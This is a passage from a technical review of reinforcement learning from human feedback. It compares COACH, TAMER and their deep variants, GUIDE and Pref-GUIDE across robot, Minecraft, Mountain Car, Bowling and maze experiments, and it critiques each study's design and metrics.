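MacGlashan and colleagues also compared COACH and TAMER on the TurtleBot, with one of the researchers as the trainer. The robot could move forward or backward, turn either way, or do nothing. The trainer taught it three behaviours directly:

- following the pink ball
- approaching the ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near
- turning away from the ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near

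Two other behaviours combined several lessons. To make the robot alternate between the ball and the cylinder, the trainer taught it to approach the ball and turn away when close, then to do the same with the cylinder. To make it go to the cylinder, the trainer used lure training, a method from animal training. The robot first learned to follow the ball, and the trainer then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder. A press worth +4 reinforced everything it had done on the way. With COACH, the robot afterwards went to the cylinder without the ball.

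COACH learned all five behaviours, each in less than two minutes, including the time the trainer spent checking the result. TAMER learned only the three direct ones. In the alternating task, it forgot some of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder, and the robot drifted off course.

TAMER failed at lure training because MacGlashan and colleagues spread each press over actions only 0.2 to 0.8 seconds old, a window far too short to cover a walk to the cylinder. Lengthening the window would not be an easy fix, since one minute would cover about 1,800 actions. But this is a credit assignment problem, and an algorithm that read feedback as advantage would have the same trouble with a short trace.

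The forgetting is better evidence about the reading, because both algorithms used the same image features. But the researchers present the study as qualitative, and they report no training times for TAMER or success rates over repeated attempts. Their trainer also deliberately tapered praise, which COACH is designed to handle. The study shows that COACH can train a robot quickly, but not how much faster it is than TAMER.

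### Minecraft with two expert trainers

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* compares Deep COACH with Deep TAMER and the original COACH in a Minecraft room of 10 by 10 cells, where the agent could move forward, turn left or turn right. All three algorithms started with the same encoder, which the researchers had trained on 10,000 images from a randomly moving agent. Two of the researchers then trained the agents, and Deep COACH learned satisfactory behaviour in 10 to 15 minutes.

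In one task, the agent had to walk to a gold block in the middle of the room. The researchers scored each episode by giving 200 points for reaching the block and subtracting one per step, but did not show the agent the score. An agent that had not reached the block after 200 steps scored −200. Over five trials, Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both learned to reach the block consistently within a few episodes. The original COACH sometimes completed an episode but failed to generalise.

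The clearest difference in this task was between COACH and Deep COACH, which both treat feedback as advantage. Deep COACH adds a small network, replay of stored presses and an entropy term. Deep TAMER treats feedback as a value to predict, but it has a similar network and replay, and it reached the block about as reliably as Deep COACH. These additions seem to have mattered more than how each algorithm interprets feedback.

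Deep TAMER needed many button presses early in training before its behaviour changed visibly. This could be because of how it interprets feedback or because it had no entropy term. Without testing a version of Deep COACH that lacks the entropy term, we can't tell how much of Deep COACH's responsiveness comes from treating feedback as advantage.

In the other task, the agent had to walk clockwise around the edge of the room. The researchers ran this task three times with each algorithm, for 500 steps, and tracked the agent's distance from the centre and its angle around it. Deep COACH settled into a regular circuit. Deep TAMER walked around the edge but stopped often, and the original COACH showed little regular motion.

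Deep TAMER sometimes got stuck turning left and right. It applied each press to all actions between 0.2 and 2 seconds old, so consecutive presses could affect some of the same turns. Deep COACH used a shift of one step and a short trace, which reduced the overlap. Both algorithms also sometimes forgot what they had learned. Deep COACH nearly always recovered after a few updates, but in some trials Deep TAMER never did.

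According to the paper, a standard reinforcement learning agent would fail at this task if it received rewards at the corners and penalties for crossing the middle. It would stay at one corner and collect reward, which is another positive reward cycle. But the researchers did not test an algorithm that adds up feedback, so the experiment compares only the value and advantage readings.

The trainers knew how the algorithms worked and had chosen the settings by long, informal tuning. To reduce bias, they left several hours between trials and did a warm-up run before each one, but they could still have trained their own algorithm more skilfully. Poole and Lee regard COACH as a potentially better alternative to TAMER, but say it is unclear how COACH compares with versions of TAMER that add a critic or also learn from a programmed reward.

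### Adding a critic

Sow and Taylor tested the interpretation of feedback as reward with VR-COACH, the version of COACH that restores a learned critic. Their results appear in an unpublished manuscript formatted as a 2021 conference paper. It gives the discount factor for one experiment as 0.95 in one sentence and 0.99 in another, so readers should treat its details with some caution.

The experiment with the contradictory discount factor used Mountain Car. A program gave +1 when the car pushed in the direction it was already moving and −1 otherwise. After about 15 minutes of training, VR-COACH needed an average of about 120 steps to reach the hilltop over 30 runs, compared with 140 for COACH and 150 for TAMER. VR-COACH was already close to 120 steps near the start of training.

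This simulated trainer labels actions as right or wrong, so the experiment shows that an algorithm designed for reward can learn quickly from feedback that means something else. All three algorithms could in principle learn the trainer's rule exactly. TAMER, for example, only has to predict +1 for one direction and −1 for the other. If all three had learned the rule, the car would have taken the same number of steps under each. The differences in step count therefore reflect incomplete learning or random choices of action, which depend on the networks and step sizes as well as on how each algorithm reads the feedback.

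Adding up praise at high discount factors made the car drive in circles in Knox and Stone's earlier experiment, but not here. One likely reason is that the program punished every wrong push, whereas Knox and Stone's models came from people who mostly praised. Knox and Stone's agents also practised for 4,000 episodes, which gave them more time to find a cycle.

For the gold-block task in Minecraft, Sow and Taylor wrote a program that compared the agent's distance from the block before and after each step. Over ten trials, all three deep algorithms learned to reach the block consistently. Deep VR-COACH learned soonest and took the fewest steps.

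Feedback of this kind suits an algorithm that adds it up. If the trainer's signal equals the distance gained or lost, no loop has a positive total. The agent ends each loop at the distance where it started, so the gains and losses cancel. Turning on the spot doesn't change the distance, so the agent gets no immediate feedback about which way to turn. A critic can pass credit from later steps back to the turn, while Deep TAMER has to rely on its time window. The simulated trainer may therefore have favoured VR-COACH, whereas a person could press "good" when the agent turned the right way.

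The ranking of the methods changed when ten people trained agents to play Atari Bowling by pressing "good" or "bad" for about 15 minutes. Deep TAMER scored more than 100 points after a few episodes and was still ahead at the end, while Deep COACH and Deep VR-COACH improved slowly. Warnell and colleagues also had success with Deep TAMER in this game.

Sow and Taylor attribute the result to the sparse, delayed reward in Bowling, which they believe makes learning hard for actor-critic algorithms. A simpler explanation may be that their agent's window was too short to cover the delay before a trainer responds. They reused the settings from Minecraft, where the agent stores windows of at most ten steps. At the speed of Warnell and colleagues' Bowling agent, ten steps cover only half a second, while their trainers usually took 2 to 4 seconds to respond. Deep TAMER's window was long enough to include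 that delay.

If Sow and Taylor's agent acted at a similar speed, most of the trainer's presses for Deep COACH and Deep VR-COACH were never directly credited to the throws that prompted them. Deep VR-COACH could still pass credit back through its critic, but only gradually, over dozens of steps. A fair test would give all three algorithms enough time to connect a throw with the trainer's response.

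### Presses, minutes and episodes

Which algorithm looks faster can also depend on whether speed is measured by training time or by the number of button presses. People training Deep TAMER in Bowling and Deep COACH in Minecraft spent similar amounts of time, but the Deep TAMER trainers pressed a button about 1,000 times and the Deep COACH trainers fewer than 100. The difference might reflect the games, since the Minecraft agent made decisions far less often.

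Measuring learning speed in episodes can be misleading when episodes vary in length. In the 8-by-5 grid, the simulated trainer commented on every step, so an agent that timed out received 1,000 signals in one episode, while an agent on the best route received nine. A graph of progress by episode shows both as the same amount of training, which makes slow learners appear to use less feedback than they do.

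The number of presses also leaves out the time the trainer spends watching. Deep COACH and VR-COACH both keep learning while the trainer is silent, so they might need fewer presses but more watching time. Minutes of attention are the better measure if the trainer's time is scarce, and presses are better if each judgement takes effort.

### Continuous ratings as reward

Programs or a handful of people provided the feedback in most of these comparisons. In 2024, Zhang, Ji and colleagues, in *GUIDE*, reported a study with 50 adults who had no prior knowledge of the algorithms or tasks. Instead of pressing buttons, each person watched the agent and moved a mouse pointer over a scale, which gave a rating from −1 to 1 at every decision. The system assigns each rating to what the agent was doing one or two seconds earlier, depending on the task, and adds it to the programmed reward:

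$$r_t = r_t^{\text{env}} + f_t$$

GUIDE treats feedback as reward to be added up over time. It uses an actor-critic algorithm called DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient) to maximise the discounted total, with γ = 0.99. While the person gives ratings, another network learns to predict them. After ten minutes, that network supplies the ratings instead, and training continues for another ten minutes.

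The study used three games in which the agent sees only images:

- In Bowling, the agent chooses where to place the ball and when and which way to steer it.
- In Find Treasure, it searches a maze, most of which is hidden at first, and earns 10 for finding the treasure.
- In Hide-and-Seek, it earns 10 for catching an opponent that moves through a maze.

Both maze games subtract 1 from the agent's reward at each step, and a search for the treasure lasts at most 15 seconds. The researchers compared GUIDE with DDPG and SAC (Soft Actor-Critic), which learned only from programmed reward, and with a version of Deep TAMER they adapted to continuous actions.

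All methods performed similarly in Bowling, but their results differed much more in the maze games. For the 15 trainers with the highest scores on a set of cognitive tests, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 per cent higher than DDPG's and 50 per cent higher than Deep TAMER's. Averaged over all 50 trainers, it led Deep TAMER by as much as 40 percentage points. GUIDE also matched the performance of the algorithms without human feedback in half the training time.

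The comparison with DDPG is the most informative because GUIDE uses the same learning algorithm and programmed reward. It shows that live ratings can speed up learning when an algorithm adds them up. One reason seems to be that the guided agents explore better. After two minutes of feedback in Find Treasure, they uncovered the maze faster than the DDPG agents, which caught up later in training.

The comparison with Deep TAMER provides less evidence about the two readings because the methods also differed in other ways. GUIDE received continuous ratings at every step, while Deep TAMER received separate presses and spread each one over a time window. GUIDE also learned from the programmed reward, which directly indicated when it had found the treasure, while Deep TAMER learned only from the trainer's feedback. The study did not include COACH, so it did not test reward against advantage.

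GUIDE's programmed penalty removes the usual problem with high discount factors, so its success at γ = 0.99 is compatible with Knox and Stone's warning about them. Each step in the maze carries a penalty of 1, and the highest rating is 1, so a step that doesn't reach the goal can earn at most 0 in total. No loop can therefore have a positive return, and finding the treasure is always worth more than walking in circles. With the ratings alone, a loop could have a positive return.

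Zhang and colleagues also report that trainers with better cognitive test scores produced better agents. They give a p-value of 0.001 but a correlation of 7.522, which must be an error because a correlation can't exceed 1. The result still suggests that averaging results from a few skilled researchers could overstate how fast an algorithm learns from other people.

### Ratings as comparisons

*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) keeps the ten minutes of human feedback from GUIDE but changes how the system uses the ratings afterwards. Ji and Chen plotted each trainer's ratings on a map that placed similar pieces of behaviour close together. In the maze games, neighbouring points often had very different ratings. They take this as a sign that trainers change their standards as the agent improves, though lapses of attention could produce the same pattern. A network that predicts ratings directly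 has to average over these inconsistencies.

Their method assumes that a trainer's standard stays about the same for a few seconds. It compares every pair of ratings in a five-second window of ten consecutive ratings, which gives 45 comparisons. If two ratings differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale, or 0.1 points, it records no preference. A network then learns to score short clips, each containing three images and the agent's actions, by fitting the preference formula given earlier to these comparisons. The agent uses this score as reward once the trainer has left.

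Suppose a trainer first rates the dog's long path at +0.8 and the flower bed at −0.2. Later, after coming to expect more, they rate the short path at +0.3 and the long path at 0. If both periods contain equal numbers of ratings, the average for the long path is +0.4, higher than the short path's +0.3. A network that predicts average ratings would therefore prefer the wrong path. Comparisons within each period give the correct order, because the long path is rated above the flower bed in the first period and the short path is rated above the long one in the second.

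Pref-GUIDE allows for feedback that depends on the agent's current policy without treating it as advantage. It compares ratings that share the same standard, which removes the standard from the result, whereas COACH uses the trainer's changing standard as the zero point for its updates. A drawback of Pref-GUIDE, as of other preference methods, is that the learned scores have no fixed zero point, which can affect when an agent that adds them up chooses to end an episode.

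A second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, trains a separate network for each person and combines the networks' votes on which clip in a pair is better. Another network then learns from the combined votes, which reduces the influence of any one inattentive or unusual trainer.

Ji and Chen tested both versions on data from GUIDE's 50 trainers, who each gave five minutes of feedback in Bowling and ten in each maze game. They report that comparisons from a single person worked better than direct prediction of the ratings when the feedback was high quality. The voting version did well across the group. In the more complex tasks, it outperformed a detailed reward function written by experts, which Zhang and colleagues had treated as an upper limit for GUIDE.

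The comparison between single-person versions is the fairer test of the reading because both use the same ratings. Voting uses far more feedback (fifty people giving ten minutes each provide more than eight hours of ratings for a maze game), so part of its advantage may come from the amount of data. Both versions also start learning only after the person has stopped giving feedback, so they test how much an agent can learn from a recorded session, not how quickly it responds to a live trainer.
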